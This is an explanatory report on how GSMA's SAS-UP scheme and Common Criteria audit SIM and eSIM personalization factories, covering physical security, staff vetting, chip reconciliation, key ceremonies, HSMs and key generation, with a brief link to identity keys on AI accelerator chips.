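# Accreditation of chip personalization sites under GSMA SAS and Common Criteria, and its use for AI accelerator keys

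## What a personalization site does and what an audit of it covers

Chip personalization is the stage of manufacturing when a factory writes into each chip the keys, certificates and data that make it unique. SIM cards, eSIMs and bank cards all go through it. Each chip can then prove its identity because it holds a secret that no other chip holds. Anyone who copies that secret can impersonate the chip, so a mobile operator or bank that relies on the chip also relies on the factory to protect the secret, though its staff may never have visited the site.

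There are two kinds of audit for such factories. The GSM Association (GSMA), the mobile operators' trade body, runs the first under its Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS). The SAS branch for SIM and eSIM factories is SAS for UICC Production (SAS-UP), and another branch, SAS-SM, covers the servers that deliver eSIM subscriptions remotely. The second kind is done under Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products.

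### How a chip proves its identity

According to Vedder's *The Subscriber Identity Module*, GSM, the second-generation mobile system, was the first international system to authenticate its subscribers with a smart card. The card, called a SIM, holds a secret key known as Ki. When a phone joins the network, the network sends it a random number. The SIM runs that number and Ki through an algorithm and returns the result. The operator does the same calculation with its own copy of Ki and admits the phone if the two results match. Neither side sends Ki over the air. A second calculation on the same two inputs gives the key that encrypts the call.

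The factory normally creates Ki, writes it into the card and puts a copy in an output file for the operator. GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (FS.04, version 9.2, 2023), the standard for SIM factories, lists Ki among the contents of these files and requires the site to protect their confidentiality, integrity and availability. A classic SIM key therefore exists in at least two places from the start, and also in the output file while it is on its way to the operator.

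The UICC is the chip platform on which SIM applications run. The eUICC, which most people call an eSIM, is the version that can receive an operator's profile remotely. A profile is the bundle of data and applications, including Ki, that a plastic SIM would carry. An eUICC usually leaves the factory before anyone knows which operator its owner will choose, so unlike a plastic SIM, it cannot share a secret with that operator in advance. Instead, it holds a private key and a certificate that ties the matching public key to that chip. To fetch a profile, the chip signs a fresh random value from the operator's download server. The server checks the signature against the public key, then checks who signed the certificate, so the operator never needs a copy of the private key.

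Behind the certificate is a chain of signatures:

GSMA Certificate Issuer → eUICC manufacturer (EUM) → individual eUICC

GSMA appoints the issuer, which holds the root key. The issuer signs the EUM's certificate, and the EUM signs the certificate of every eUICC it makes with its own private key. A server that has only the root certificate can therefore check any chip from any maker. Version 2.3 of GSMA's certificate policy for eUICCs (GSMA, 2026) also allows intermediate authorities in this chain. GSMA's *eSIM Certificates* has three entries for issuers, one for machine-to-machine chips and two for consumer and IoT devices.

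To get an EUM certificate, a manufacturer generates its own key pair and signs its request with the new private key, which proves that it holds that key. Under the policy, the issuer must confirm that the company exists and does business at its stated address, and must obtain GSMA's approval before signing. According to GSMA's *eSIM Compliance Report 2025* (2025), the hardware, the software, the chip's functions and the site must be certified first. FS.04 describes SAS-UP as voluntary, but GSMA said in June 2025 that no eUICC manufacturer can obtain a certificate for its products without it. That answer appears in *GSMA Inquiry Around eUICC / eSA Certification Scheme*, a set of questions from Security Explorations, a Polish research lab.

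### What a leak costs

The harm from a stolen key depends a great deal on which key it is.

A thief who has the Ki of one SIM can clone that subscription. In GSM, the thief can also decrypt the subscriber's calls, because the network sends the random number unencrypted. The operator can cancel the card and issue another.

A leaked private key from one eUICC affects more than that chip, because every operator's download server will accept it. Security Explorations' *eSIM security* describes how the lab used the key from a single commercial eUICC to download readable profiles from several operators, including AT&T, Vodafone and China Mobile. The lab had bought these profiles, and it does not expect the key to give access to profiles already bound to other people's chips. But the profiles contained operator secrets that a secure chip is meant to hide, including keys that the lab warns operators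 might share across many cards.

A batch file is worth more to a thief than a single card because it can hold the Ki of every card in an order. Whoever copies it gets all those subscriptions at once, without touching a card. The cards keep working, and nothing on them shows that a copy exists. If the operator finds out, it faces replacing the whole batch.

A thief with the EUM signing key doesn't need a real chip. The thief can generate a new key pair, sign a certificate for it and run a software imitation of an eUICC that download servers would accept as genuine, and can repeat this without limit. Osmocom's *GSMA SGP.26* explains that GSMA publishes the private keys of its test hierarchy, so anyone can sign a test certificate for a chip or a server. This does no harm because the live system does not accept test certificates. A leaked EUM key would let anyone who had it sign chip certificates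 in one manufacturer's branch of the live system. Name constraints in the EUM's certificate should confine the forgeries to that manufacturer's own range of chips, and GSMA has confirmed to Security Explorations that a procedure for revoking an EUM certificate exists. But revocation would invalidate the genuine chips under that certificate along with the forged ones, and many of the genuine chips are on circuit boards inside phones and meters.

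### The steps at a site

GSMA's *SAS for UICC Production (SAS-UP) Scope Definitions* (2023), version 2.1, divides the work of a site into four activities.

Data generation comes first. For a classic SIM, the site typically takes an input file from the operator and produces the data for the production line and a response file for the operator. For an eUICC, it also creates the chip's individual certificate. GSMA's FS.04 places the generation of each eUICC's key pair in this phase, before personalization. In that arrangement, the private keys exist outside the chips for a time, and the site has to guard them like any other batch of secrets. The data may also be for a different site, in which case it has to be sent there.

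Personalization means writing credentials into a chip. A site may do this on individual cards, on small packages meant for soldering, or on whole wafers, where it writes to many chips in parallel, normally during wafer testing. Personalization can also happen in two steps. An accredited site first writes unique hardware credentials into the chip while the chip is under its direct physical and logical control. Later, perhaps in another company's plant, those credentials are used to authenticate the chip so that an accredited site can load the SIM's own credentials remotely.

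Managing PKI certificates (PKI is public key infrastructure, the chain described above) concerns the EUM key. The site generates the key pair, sends the certificate request to the issuer, stores the private key and controls its use in signing chip certificates. GSMA grades this activity "PKI Live" if auditors saw the controls working with real GSMA certificates, and "PKI Ready" if they saw them working only with test certificates or another authority's certificates.

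Packaging is the last step. For cards, it can mean little more than wrapping them for sale in shops. For wafers, the site cuts out the individual chips, separates good from bad, loads the good ones onto reels and accounts for them.

Many kinds of company do some part of this work. GSMA's *SAS for UICC Production (SAS-UP)* listed 67 sites in April 2024, including those of card makers such as Thales and IDEMIA, the chip companies Qualcomm, Samsung and Infineon, and the packaging firms ASE and Amkor. Many of the sites were accredited for only part of the work, so a reader of a certificate has to check its scope. The sister scheme, for subscription management, can also accredit a site for only some activities. Valid's certificate for a site near Madrid, *Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS) Subscription Management (SM)* (2026), runs to June 2028. It covers data preparation and data-centre operations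 but marks the discovery service, which tells a phone that a profile is waiting, as out of scope.

SAS-UP also does not cover the software development, chip design and chip manufacture that come before the four activities. It does not cover what happens once the chip is in a phone either, including the remote delivery of profiles.

### What the site has to protect, and from what

In FS.04 (version 9.2, 2023), GSMA sorts a site's assets into two classes. Class 1, the more sensitive, includes operators' keys (such as Ki), private keys, and personalized chips, whether finished, half-finished or rejected. Rejected chips are included because a card that fails a print check may still contain a working key. Class 2 includes blank chips, public keys, PINs, subscriber numbers and most production records. An encrypted copy of a class 1 item counts as class 2, but the key that decrypts it counts as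 class 1 if that key is unencrypted.

The standard then names eight threats.

| Code in FS.04 | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- |
| T_DOUB_TEC | A technical fault produces a duplicate chip or a mismatch |
| T_DOUB_REW | A duplicate survives because nobody destroyed the original after rework |
| T_DOUB_REU | Someone uses the same secret data twice |
| T_LOSS | Classified assets go missing, or someone steals them |
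| T_CONT | Assets get mixed up on the production floor |
| T_DISC | Classified information gets out |
| T_MODIF | Someone changes classified information without authority |
| T_SEF | Security fails in some other way, by accident or on purpose |

Three of the eight threats involve duplicates. A duplicate can be made by accident, as when a machine restarts after a jam and writes the same record to a second card, so the standard treats honest error and malice together. It does distinguish four groups of people: employees with and without authority to enter the sensitive process, and outsiders with and without it. GSMA also maps the threats onto thirteen production steps, from receipt of the order to transport between sites. Loss, disclosure, unauthorized change and general security failure apply to all thirteen steps, but only personalization is subject to all eight threats.

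The scope of an audit follows from this list, though GSMA does not present the list as exhaustive. The detailed requirements are in a separate document, FS.18. FS.04 groups those that apply to SIM production under ten headings. Four cover how the company is run: its security policy, including a plan for continuing production after a failure; who is responsible for what; how it handles information; and how it vets and manages staff. One covers the building. The other five cover the production work: keys and certificates, production data, the movement of stock, the site's computers and networks, and the two-step form of personalization. None of the ten covers the chip's resistance to attack.

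### Site accreditation and product certification

That omission is deliberate. Site accreditation and product certification are separate findings, and either can fail while the other holds. In site accreditation, outside auditors find that a named place meets security requirements for named activities. In product certification, a laboratory and a certification body find that a chip or its software resists defined attacks.

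A technician who copies an output file at a SIM factory onto a memory stick would have the keys, even if no laboratory could extract one from the chips. Testing the chips would not reveal this theft, which is T_DISC in the table above.

By contrast, Security Explorations broke Kigen's eUICC in 2025 through flaws in its Java Card software, which runs small applications on smart cards. Kigen had an accredited site in Dublin on GSMA's 2024 list, and neither company's account points to a leak from a factory. Kigen's *Patches Distributed and All Customers Notified* (2025) instead emphasizes an industry test profile that allowed unverified applications to be installed. On either account, the weakness was in software on the chip, and secure production would not have prevented it. In answers from September 2024, included in Security Explorations' *GSMA Inquiry*, GSMA explained that SAS certifies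 the production security of manufacturing sites and that its rule on notifying third parties covers incidents that affect the site.

A Common Criteria product certificate can cover both findings, because it can include a check on the sites where the product was developed and made. *eUICC for Consumer and IoT Devices Protection Profile* (2025) is a certification report by BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, on GSMA's template of requirements for eUICC software. The template requires the general assurance level EAL4 plus two stricter components. AVA_VAN.5 requires resistance to highly capable attackers, and ALC_DVS.2 concerns the security of development and production sites.

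Product certification of eUICCs took some years to become standard. By GSMA's count, makers declared 116 consumer eUICC products between 2017 and 2025. For 24 of them, the maker declared no compliance with the software security requirements, an option GSMA has not allowed since 2019. Another 47 went through an interim method that GSMA dropped in 2023.

### Who runs the schemes, and for whom

The GSM Association launched SAS, the operators' scheme, in the spring of 2000. Gregson (2000), in *GSM association launches security initiative*, reported that the aim was a standard level of security across the industry that would protect the interests of GSM operators. The motive was also commercial: according to GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS)* (2019), a shared audit saves each operator the expense of inspecting its suppliers and spares the suppliers repeated inspections. The factory pays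 for the audit. Under GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2023), the methodology that accompanies FS.04 (document FS.05, version 10.0), two auditors from different companies carry out the inspection. GSMA selects the companies by tender and issues the certificate. Suppliers review the standard every year together with the operators and the auditors.

Governments back Common Criteria. German law makes BSI responsible for issuing certificates, and laboratories that BSI recognizes usually do the evaluations. Agreements between states let one country accept another's certificates under certain conditions, so a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the whole process in each market. Government and commercial buyers use Common Criteria for all sorts of IT products, including smart cards.

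An AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs large AI models, can carry a device identity key much like an eUICC's, with a certificate that leads back to the chip's maker. A regulator who wanted to track such chips by their keys would have to trust that nobody copied the keys during manufacture and that only the maker can sign certificates in its name. Mobile operators have had to trust SIM factories in much the same way, and they have used SAS to check those factories since 2000.

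## Protecting the building, the staff and the stock

The detailed rules for SIM factories are in GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme* (2023), version 9.1 of the document known as FS.18. Its main part lists requirements, which mostly use "shall" and seldom include a number, beside guidelines, which mostly use "should" and describe one acceptable way to meet each requirement. Figures such as the number of days to keep camera footage are in the guidelines. These figures may have changed since 2023, because Valid's 2026 certificate refers to version 11.1.

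### Deciding what needs protection

A site begins with a risk assessment, because GSMA expects it to base the strength of its walls, alarms and other controls on the results. The guidelines suggest repeating the assessment about once a year. Managers list the sensitive assets, sort them by class and trace each one through the building from creation to destruction. This shows them which rooms hold keys or personalized chips, and at what stage.

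Someone also has to be responsible for each asset at all times. Even a tray of cards waiting between two machines is easy to steal from if each shift thinks the other is watching it. The site appoints a security manager, who may have other duties. Managers from different departments, including senior ones, meet at least once a quarter to resolve security problems. Auditors ask for the latest risk assessment and evidence that these meetings took place.

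### The building

While on site, every sensitive asset should always stay inside a high security area (HSA), a zone with defined boundaries and protection. A site may have several levels of HSA, such as a personalization workshop with a stricter vault inside it. The fences, lights and guards at the outer boundary are mainly meant to deter burglars.

During a break-in, the walls and doors have to hold until help arrives. GSMA's guidelines don't set a number of minutes; the site works out how long its response takes and sets the resistance of its secure areas accordingly. Suppose that a door takes ten minutes to force and guards need eight minutes to reach it. If a vibration sensor goes off after one minute, the guards arrive after nine, before the door gives way. If the only sensor is a switch that trips when the door opens, they arrive after eighteen, and the thieves have had eight minutes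 inside. GSMA therefore asks for sensors that detect an attack while it is under way, at doors, windows, roof openings and weak walls. Emergency exits should have locks that bolt at several points, and cutting the hinges should not open the door.

Entrances to an HSA should admit one person at a time so that an intruder can't walk in behind an employee. Anti-passback controls block a card that has been used to enter but not to leave, so an employee can't pass it back to someone outside. Vaults, data processing rooms, server rooms and key ceremony rooms should have either two-factor entry, such as a card and a PIN, or dual control. GSMA offers these as alternatives, but a PIN only stops a thief with a stolen card. To prevent an authorized employee from being alone with the keys, the site needs dual control.

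An employee who can edit access rights could get into any room, so the system should log every change under the name of the person who made it. Deliveries go through a buffer zone that keeps drivers apart from secure-area staff.

A fire alarm weakens many of these controls at once because people must be able to get out quickly, so an attacker might set one off deliberately. GSMA accepts that safety comes first. The site should name people to clear each HSA and others to watch the emergency exits so that nobody slips back in. Staff account for all assets before production restarts.

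Camera footage can help to prove afterwards what happened. The site should keep it for at least 90 days, or for as long as the law allows if that is less, and auditors may ask for proof of the legal limit. As a guide, cameras that follow people and sealed boxes should record more than 3 frames per second, and those that cover the handling of individual chips more than 6. Three frames per second is enough to follow a person across a room but might miss a hand palming a card. Production records may outlast the footage, because GSMA expects a batch's production history to be available for up to 12 months (FS.04, version 9.2, 2023). If an operator reports a cloned card after six months, the site can probably find out who worked on the batch but may no longer have footage of the work.

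Auditors test much of this themselves. Under FS.05 (version 10.0, 2023), the site provides plans marking every camera, alarm sensor and entrance. The auditors inspect the outside of the building, then the inside, setting off sensors and opening emergency exits to see whether the alarm reaches the control room. They also watch how the guards work there. When the pandemic stopped travel, GSMA's *SAS-UP Covid-19 Methodology Variations* (2023) moved much of the renewal audit to video calls but listed physical security and production among the things auditors cannot check remotely. Its sample plan had six remote sessions, followed by five half-days at the site. A separate, fully remote process let some sites obtain a certificate, normally on condition that auditors visited once they could travel.

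### The staff

Walls and alarms do little against people who are allowed inside. In FS.04, GSMA names authorized employees as possible culprits in all but one of its eight threats, a duplicate caused by a technical fault.

The controls start with recruitment, when the site formally interviews each applicant and verifies their education and past jobs. Where local law allows, it also checks for criminal records and bad credit, and GSMA suggests repeating those two checks every one or two years. New employees sign a confidentiality agreement that still binds them after they leave. They take security training when they join and again about once a year, and anyone who falls behind should lose access to the secure areas and systems. When people leave, the site follows a checklist to recover its property and cancel their access, so that they can't use an old badge to get back in.

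Temporary staff and contractors sign confidentiality agreements too, and GSMA advises sites to keep temporary staff out of key management. If another company does part of the accredited work, its contract must make it responsible for meeting SAS requirements and give the site the right to audit it.

The site also divides up the work. People who process production data should not administer the production systems, and administrators should not review the logs. Otherwise one person could copy a file of keys and then erase the record of it.

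The auditors choose which employee files to see, so that the site can't prepare a few perfect ones. They also ask for two years of training records, and for job descriptions and leavers' checklists. If the site later drops a screening step for new recruits, it has to notify GSMA. Under FS.05, GSMA assesses personnel controls using documents, interviews and records, and for the building it adds live observation, tests and camera footage. Auditors can set off an alarm to check that it works, but they have no similar test for whether an employee would take a bribe.

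Screening may turn up heavy debts or an old conviction, which could make a recruit easier to bribe. It cannot detect a criminal group's approach to an employee three years later, and in some countries the law may prevent the site from checking again. Limiting how much one person can do protects the site better. With dual control, a thief has to corrupt two people. When rejected chips are destroyed, GSMA makes this harder by saying that the two people should come from separate business areas and that the pairing should vary, so it is difficult to know in advance whom to approach. But two people who have agreed to steal can also sign for a count that neither of them made. The paperwork would look correct, and the theft would be discovered only if somebody compared it with the footage in time, or if the counts did not match at a later stage.

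Coercion is harder to deal with than bribery. An employee whose family is under threat may have a clean record and every reason to act normally. GSMA expects sites to let staff report suspicions in confidence, but this would help a threatened employee only if they dared to do so. *PCI Card Production* (PCI Security Standards Council, 2013), the equivalent rules for bank cards, has a section on duress buttons, which let a threatened employee call for help. The physical security chapter of FS.18 does not mention them.

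### The stock

The main defence against the theft of chips is to count them. Staff count each batch into personalization under dual control, with either two people counting the whole batch separately or one counting while the other watches. They count it again and record the handover whenever someone else takes responsibility for it. Between stages, they lock it in a cage, trolley or cupboard. GSMA expects full counts of plastic card bodies at every stage but accepts that the tiny modules that go into them are difficult to count. For those, the site can start from the manufacturer's count of good modules on each reel and track how many it uses.

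Card counters typically count the edges of the cards in a stack, so they count a blank card the same as a live one. A thief who replaces five live cards with blanks leaves the total unchanged. The site therefore has to control its blanks too. It should check the quantity of everything that enters the production area, including unrelated products such as bank cards.

At packing, staff do a final count and immediately close the box with a tamper-evident seal. A camera, preferably overhead, should film the chips continuously from the count to the sealing. From then on, staff usually count boxes instead of chips. A sealed box can wait in a secure production or dispatch area for up to 48 hours if it is visible on camera. After that, it should go to a separate room with its own access control. Staff release goods only to someone with the right documents, and they get a receipt. A certified site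 may send an eUICC only to another SAS-UP production site until the chip can accept an operator's profile.

Rejects may still contain working keys, so the site should destroy them daily or weekly. Two employees match the rejects against the records, then either watch every one go into the shredder or lock them in a feeder that the two can only open together. Afterwards they check that nothing is stuck in the machine. The shredder should cut the active part of each chip to half its size in at least one direction. That typically means pieces of 2 to 3 mm for the smallest plug-in SIMs and 3 to 4 mm for larger ones. Embedded chips need special equipment.

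At the audit, the site presents its production flow with the numbers of good, rejected and unused chips at the end of personalization. The auditors then walk the production line and take samples. Each count should have a date, a time and the names of the people who did it, so that an auditor can pick a count from the records and look for it in the camera footage.

### A batch with five chips missing

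Here is how the count would go for an invented batch of 10,000 chips.

| Step | Count in the record | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank chips issued to personalization | 10,000 | 0 |
| End of personalization | 9,940 finished, 55 rejected, none unused | 5 |
| Packing | 9,940 finished | 5 |
| Destruction | 55 rejected | 5 |

The gap appears at the end of personalization, when the finished and rejected chips add up to only 9,995. The site will notice it then only if it reconciles the batch at that point, which GSMA strongly recommends. The required reconciliation comes at the end of production. By then, more people have handled the batch in more rooms, so the site has more places to search.

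The person who signed for the batch during personalization must explain the gap first. GSMA lets the site choose the job titles, but the records must show who was responsible, and someone independent of production should review them. The gap may have an innocent cause, such as five chips stuck in a machine or lying in another batch's reject bin, or a miscount by both people at the start.

If a search finds nothing, the machine's log can help show whether the missing chips were personalized. A count of 9,995 personalized chips suggests that the missing five are blanks, but a count of 10,000 means that five working SIMs are gone and that the operator is about to receive a file containing their keys. To find out which five, the site may have to read the identity of every chip it still has. The operator could then cancel the missing identities before anybody uses them. The site can't safely make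 five replacements from the same data, because the originals may still exist.

If nobody can explain the gap, the site assesses the risk, takes "appropriate action" and should enter the case in a register of unresolved discrepancies. GSMA doesn't set a number of missing chips that a site may ignore, or a number at which it has to scrap the batch. The register is most useful for finding patterns. Five chips missing from one batch might be a miscount, but miscounting would not easily explain five missing from each of ten batches on the same shift.

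### Internal audits and incidents

GSMA's auditors would probably never see that batch. A standard audit of a plant that makes ordinary SIMs takes two auditors four days, and they look at samples. Valid's certificate makes the site responsible for staying compliant between audits and includes a warning that certification can't guarantee that breaches won't happen.

The site therefore has to audit itself, which GSMA describes at three levels. Staff or supervisors do routine checks. Someone from outside the area periodically verifies that those checks took place and that the controls work. The site also reviews the whole audit program for gaps from time to time. The checks should cover different shifts and products, and GSMA warns that a program that is too rigid can miss new problems. GSMA's auditors ask to see completed checklists and how the site followed up the faults it found. Sparse records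 suggest that the controls may work only when auditors are expected.

The site must investigate any security incident and limit the damage, whether the cause is a broken rule, a hacked system or a burglary. GSMA counts a stock discrepancy as a security incident, so the five missing chips would qualify. Under the guidelines, the site should also analyze the impact and notify any outside party that might be affected, such as the operator. Version 9.1 includes this duty only in the guideline column, but in September 2024 GSMA described it to Security Explorations as part of the requirement itself, perhaps with a later version in mind. Either way, the site is the first to judge who might be affected, and version 9.1 sets no deadline for telling an operator.

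### What flexible requirements gain and cost

GSMA calls its requirements "in general, non-prescriptive". A site may use controls of its own choice if they achieve the same objective.

This flexibility is useful because sites differ. A factory with guards at the gate can manage with weaker doors than one that waits twenty minutes for the police. Card counters are no use to a plant that personalizes whole wafers, and some countries forbid background checks that others allow. Flexibility also makes it harder to pass just by following a checklist. Auditors can reject a site that has followed the guidelines if they see too little evidence that its controls work in practice.

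Detailed rules can also become outdated. Version 3.0 of the PCI Security Standards Council's card production rules added requirements for rail freight and an appendix on security operations centers. A scheme that requires only appropriate protection might have covered both without an amendment. But GSMA has also revised FS.18 often, with thirteen versions between July 2016 and February 2023, and some of the changes dealt with new arrangements such as cloud hosting.

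The main drawback is that people relying on the certificate cannot tell from it how well a site is protected. Two accredited sites may have doors that resist attack for very different times, and neither figure is on the certificate. The auditors also compare each site with what they and their colleagues have accepted at similar sites, which an outsider cannot check. A customer who wants to know more can ask the site for its audit report, which the site is free to share but GSMA does not give to customers.

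The guidelines reduce this problem because they are much more specific than the requirements, and a site that departs from them has to persuade two auditors that its own method is as good. This flexibility seems reasonable for doors and cameras, where the right choice depends on the building. It is less reasonable for missing chips, since five lost SIMs do the same harm wherever they were made. An operator that wants a fixed limit on losses, or a deadline for being told about them, has to write it into its contract with the factory.

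## Protecting keys and data from generation to injection

Someone can copy a key without moving a chip, so counting chips doesn't protect the keys. To prevent copying, a site has to control who can see each key, in what form and on which machine. GSMA sets out these controls mainly in four chapters of FS.18 (version 9.1, 2023), which cover keys and certificates, production data, computer networks and two-step personalization.

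A thief would want either of two private keys used in making an eUICC: the chip's own identity key or the key the manufacturer (EUM) uses to sign chip certificates. The signing key has to be created first, often long before the chip.

### The key ceremony

The manufacturer creates its signing key in a key ceremony, a formal, witnessed session in which staff generate keys in a hardware security module (HSM) or load keys into one. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that generates, stores and uses keys. GSMA expects the site to manage keys in a separate part of the high security area, with cameras, an intrusion alarm and a log of who enters. A key manager is in charge, with a deputy, and everyone taking part should have formally accepted their role.

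In a typical ceremony, participants first check the HSM's serial number and firmware against the paperwork. Two people log in with separate credentials and start key generation. The HSM picks a random whole number *d* of about 256 bits as the private key. It multiplies a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve by *d* to get another point, which is the public key. Computing *d* from the public key would take too long to be practical. The HSM exports only the public key, and everyone present signs the record.

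If someone replaced the HSM's firmware before the key ceremony, the ceremony could follow its script exactly and still produce a key that a thief knows. The HSM's log might also be false, so investigators would have to check delivery records, seals and older camera footage. An unauthorized backup from an HSM that has not been tampered with is easier to discover, because the log should show an export that was not in the script.

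The site may back up the signing key, but the backup needs at least as much protection as the original, and restoring it should require two people. GSMA advises against archiving the key or leaving a copy with a third party. Auditors can ask for a rehearsal with dummy keys to check whether staff follow the procedure and whether anyone could see a secret they shouldn't.

Test keys and live keys should never be on the same operational system. GSMA's *SGP.26 3.0.2* (2025), which defines the industry's test certificates, also bars them from commercial products. A test certificate in a real eUICC would probably be noticed quickly, because live servers would reject the chip. Mistaking a live key for a test key is more dangerous, because staff may leave it on a laptop and everything made with it will still work. For this reason, GSMA treats the keys of a pilot project as live.

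### Split knowledge and dual control

To protect a key, the site needs split knowledge as well as dual control. Split knowledge means that no one person ever knows a whole key. Under dual control alone, two employees could watch a screen that displays the key, and either of them could photograph it.

Split knowledge matters most for keys that have to be moved, such as a transport key, which two sites share so that one can send encrypted production data to the other. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the transport key has only eight bits.

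| | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Component A, held by the first custodian | 0110 1100 |
| Component B, held by the second custodian | 1101 1110 |
| Key, which the HSM forms from A and B | 1011 0010 |

The HSM combines the two components with an operation called XOR, which writes 1 where their bits differ and 0 where they match. If the components are random, the first custodian learns nothing about the key from component A, because each of the 256 possible keys corresponds to one possible value of B. Cutting the key in half would be much weaker, because a custodian who knew one half of a real 128-bit key would have 2^64 possibilities left to try instead of 2^128.

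To send the key, each custodian seals one component in a numbered, tamper-evident envelope. Custodians at the other site check the numbers and seals, then open the envelopes only in the ceremony room. Each enters one component, and the HSM combines them. The two sites usually confirm that they have the same key by comparing a short check value calculated from it. Once the key is loaded, the custodians destroy the components. GSMA exempts component loading from dual control, presumably because a second person close enough to supervise could also read the component.

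If a custodian loses one of the two components, nobody can rebuild the key from the other. GSMA's *FS.43 Security Guidelines for User Equipment and UICC Credential Storage v1.0* (2019), which includes advice for operators, recommends Shamir's Secret Sharing, which can avoid this problem. In a two-of-three version, the key is the height at which a straight line starts, and each custodian gets the line's height at a different later point. If the key is 5 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the three shares are 8, 11 and 14. Someone with the first two shares can work out that the line rises by 3 and starts at 5, but someone with only one share can't tell how steep the line is. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so one share reveals nothing about the key.

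Neither method protects a key from custodians who conspire. Each could write down a component during the ceremony, and they could combine the two later. Broken seals would reveal an attempt to read the components in transit, but not copying during the ceremony. The site's best evidence of that would be the footage from the ceremony room.

### Why keys stay inside an HSM

Under GSMA's guidelines, a key should be in the clear (readable) only inside an HSM. Outside the HSM, it should exist only in encrypted form or as at least two components.

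Ordinary computers make copies that are hard to track. A key that a server has used may remain in its memory, a temporary file or a backup. An administrator who copies one of these gets the key, and the original still works.

The server sends the details of a chip's certificate to the HSM, which returns a signature without ever giving the server the signing key. An attacker who controls the server can still request signatures on false certificates, but only while the access lasts, and can't copy the key. The false requests should also appear in the HSM's log. If a batch has 10,000 chips and the log shows 10,050 signatures, someone has to explain the other 50. Repeated signing after a fault might account for them, so the site needs to record its faults as well.

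For the keys that protect class 1 data, GSMA requires HSMs certified to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic devices. It explicitly applies this requirement to EUM signing keys. Broadly, an HSM at level 3, the second highest of four levels, has to resist physical intrusion and erase its unencrypted keys if someone opens its cover. The site should have a copy of the FIPS certificate that identifies the hardware and firmware. The certification requirement can conflict with the separate requirement to install security patches, because a certificate covers particular firmware versions and a patch may create a version that no laboratory has tested.

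FIPS 140-3 has replaced FIPS 140-2. NIST, the US standards institute, allowed new systems to use FIPS 140-2 devices until September 21, 2026, after which it would move their certificates to a historical list. Historical status doesn't mean that anyone has broken the device. Secure Controls Framework's *When do FIPS 140-2 validations expire and what happens after September 2026?* explains that buyers then have to check whether their own rules still accept those devices in existing systems.

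Version 9.1 of FS.18 mentions only FIPS 140-2. Valid's 2026 certificate refers to version 11.1 but does not mention HSMs. GSMA's certificate policy describes the latest FS.18 as available on request, so a customer would have to ask GSMA whether that version accepts or requires FIPS 140-3. The customer could also ask the factory for the certificate number of the HSM that holds its signing key.

A site may customize an HSM, but not its native functions, such as the random number generator. This matters because each elliptic-curve signature (ECDSA) uses a new secret number, *k*. A signature has two parts, *r* and *s*. The HSM calculates *r* from *k*, and *s* as follows, where *z* is a digest of the certificate, *d* is the private key and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit:

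*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

If an altered HSM used the same *k* for two different certificates, both signatures would have the same *r*. Anyone with the two certificates could then find *k* and the signing key:

*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

*d* = (*s*₁ × *k* − *z*₁) / *r*

The thief would not need access to the factory, because chips send their certificates to download servers. The manufacturer could detect the fault by searching its certificates for repeated values of *r*.

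An HSM that serves several purposes gives a thief more ways in. GSMA lets a company use one HSM for both eUICC production and subscription management, provided that each has its own partition, master key and network, and that a note on the site's certificate discloses the sharing. Since April 2022, GSMA has also accepted some HSMs run by cloud companies, but only for subscription management. All the partitions of such an HSM must belong to one customer, and only that customer may have access to the keys. The customer erases the HSM's contents when giving it up, and the cloud company erases them again before reusing the device.

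### The certificate request

Next, the manufacturer asks the GSMA issuer for a certificate for its new public key. The request includes that key, the manufacturer's name and registered identifier, and the name constraints that will limit which chips the certificate covers. The HSM signs the request with the new private key. Under version 2.3 of GSMA's certificate policy (2026), the issuer must reject a manufacturer that has had a security incident until GSMA's incident coordinator has approved the remedy.

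The signature doesn't prove who made the request, because an impostor could generate a key pair, put the manufacturer's name on a request and sign it correctly. The issuer therefore has to confirm that the people named in the application work for the company and are authorized to act for it. A manufacturer can help by confirming a digest of its public key through a separate channel, such as a phone call to a known number.

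If the impostor succeeded, the false certificate would contain a public key that does not match any key in the manufacturer's HSM. The issuer must notify GSMA whenever it issues a certificate of this kind, so there would be a record outside the factory. Someone at the manufacturer would still have to look at that record, and under the policy, failure to object to a certificate counts as acceptance.

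### Generating the chip's key

The site can now generate keys for individual chips. A chip's private key is also a large random number, so its safety is limited by how unpredictable the source of that number is.

GSMA requires sites to test their random number generator periodically and to keep the results. The guidelines accept either certification to a recognized international standard or good results in a series of recognized tests. The local site should have the evidence available even when the generator is part of a machine that nobody there understands in detail.

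Statistical tests can detect patterns, such as too many ones or sequences that repeat, but they can't prove that the numbers are unpredictable. Suppose the software starts a good generator once per batch, using only the time of day in seconds as its seed. The output would probably pass the tests. But a thief who knew the software would need to try only 86,400 seeds to recreate every private key in the batch, and could confirm the right seed by comparing the resulting public key with a real one. The thief wouldn't need to break in and would leave no suspicious log entry. Certification is better evidence than a statistical test if it covers how the generator gets its seed.

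Other faults are easier to find. If each key comes from a source with only 32 bits of real unpredictability, there are about 4.3 billion possible keys, and the chance that at least two chips in a batch of 100,000 share a key is about 69%. The site can find these duplicates by searching for repeated public keys, without exposing any private ones.

The software also has to use the approved source. A developer might leave in a simple generator meant for testing, or an employee might change the configuration. GSMA expects an independent party to validate the application or its settings, and the site to see the evidence before installing them. The site can then compare a digest of the software with the approved one each time the software runs, which would reveal a later change but not a fault that the validator missed.

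Some chips can generate their own key pair and send out only the public key, so the site has no private key to lose. The site still has to make sure that the public key came from a genuine chip and that the chip's generator works. A site that generates the key pairs itself, as in FS.04, doesn't need these checks but has to protect a file of private keys.

### Moving the data and writing it to the chip

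For each chip, that file contains a private key, a certificate and an identifier called the EID. GSMA expects the site to encrypt sensitive data whenever it is stored, processed or sent, unless a step needs it in readable form. If another site will do the personalization, the two sites agree on a secure transfer method.

An operator may prefer a less secure method, perhaps because its old system can't handle encrypted files. Under the guidelines, the factory should then warn the operator in writing that the method is unsuitable, but it isn't clearly required to refuse the order. The warning would help settle who was to blame after a leak, but it wouldn't protect the keys. The attack on the card maker Gemalto that became public in 2015 targeted files in transit. Interception may leave no sign at either end, so encrypting files before sending them is much more useful than investigating afterwards.

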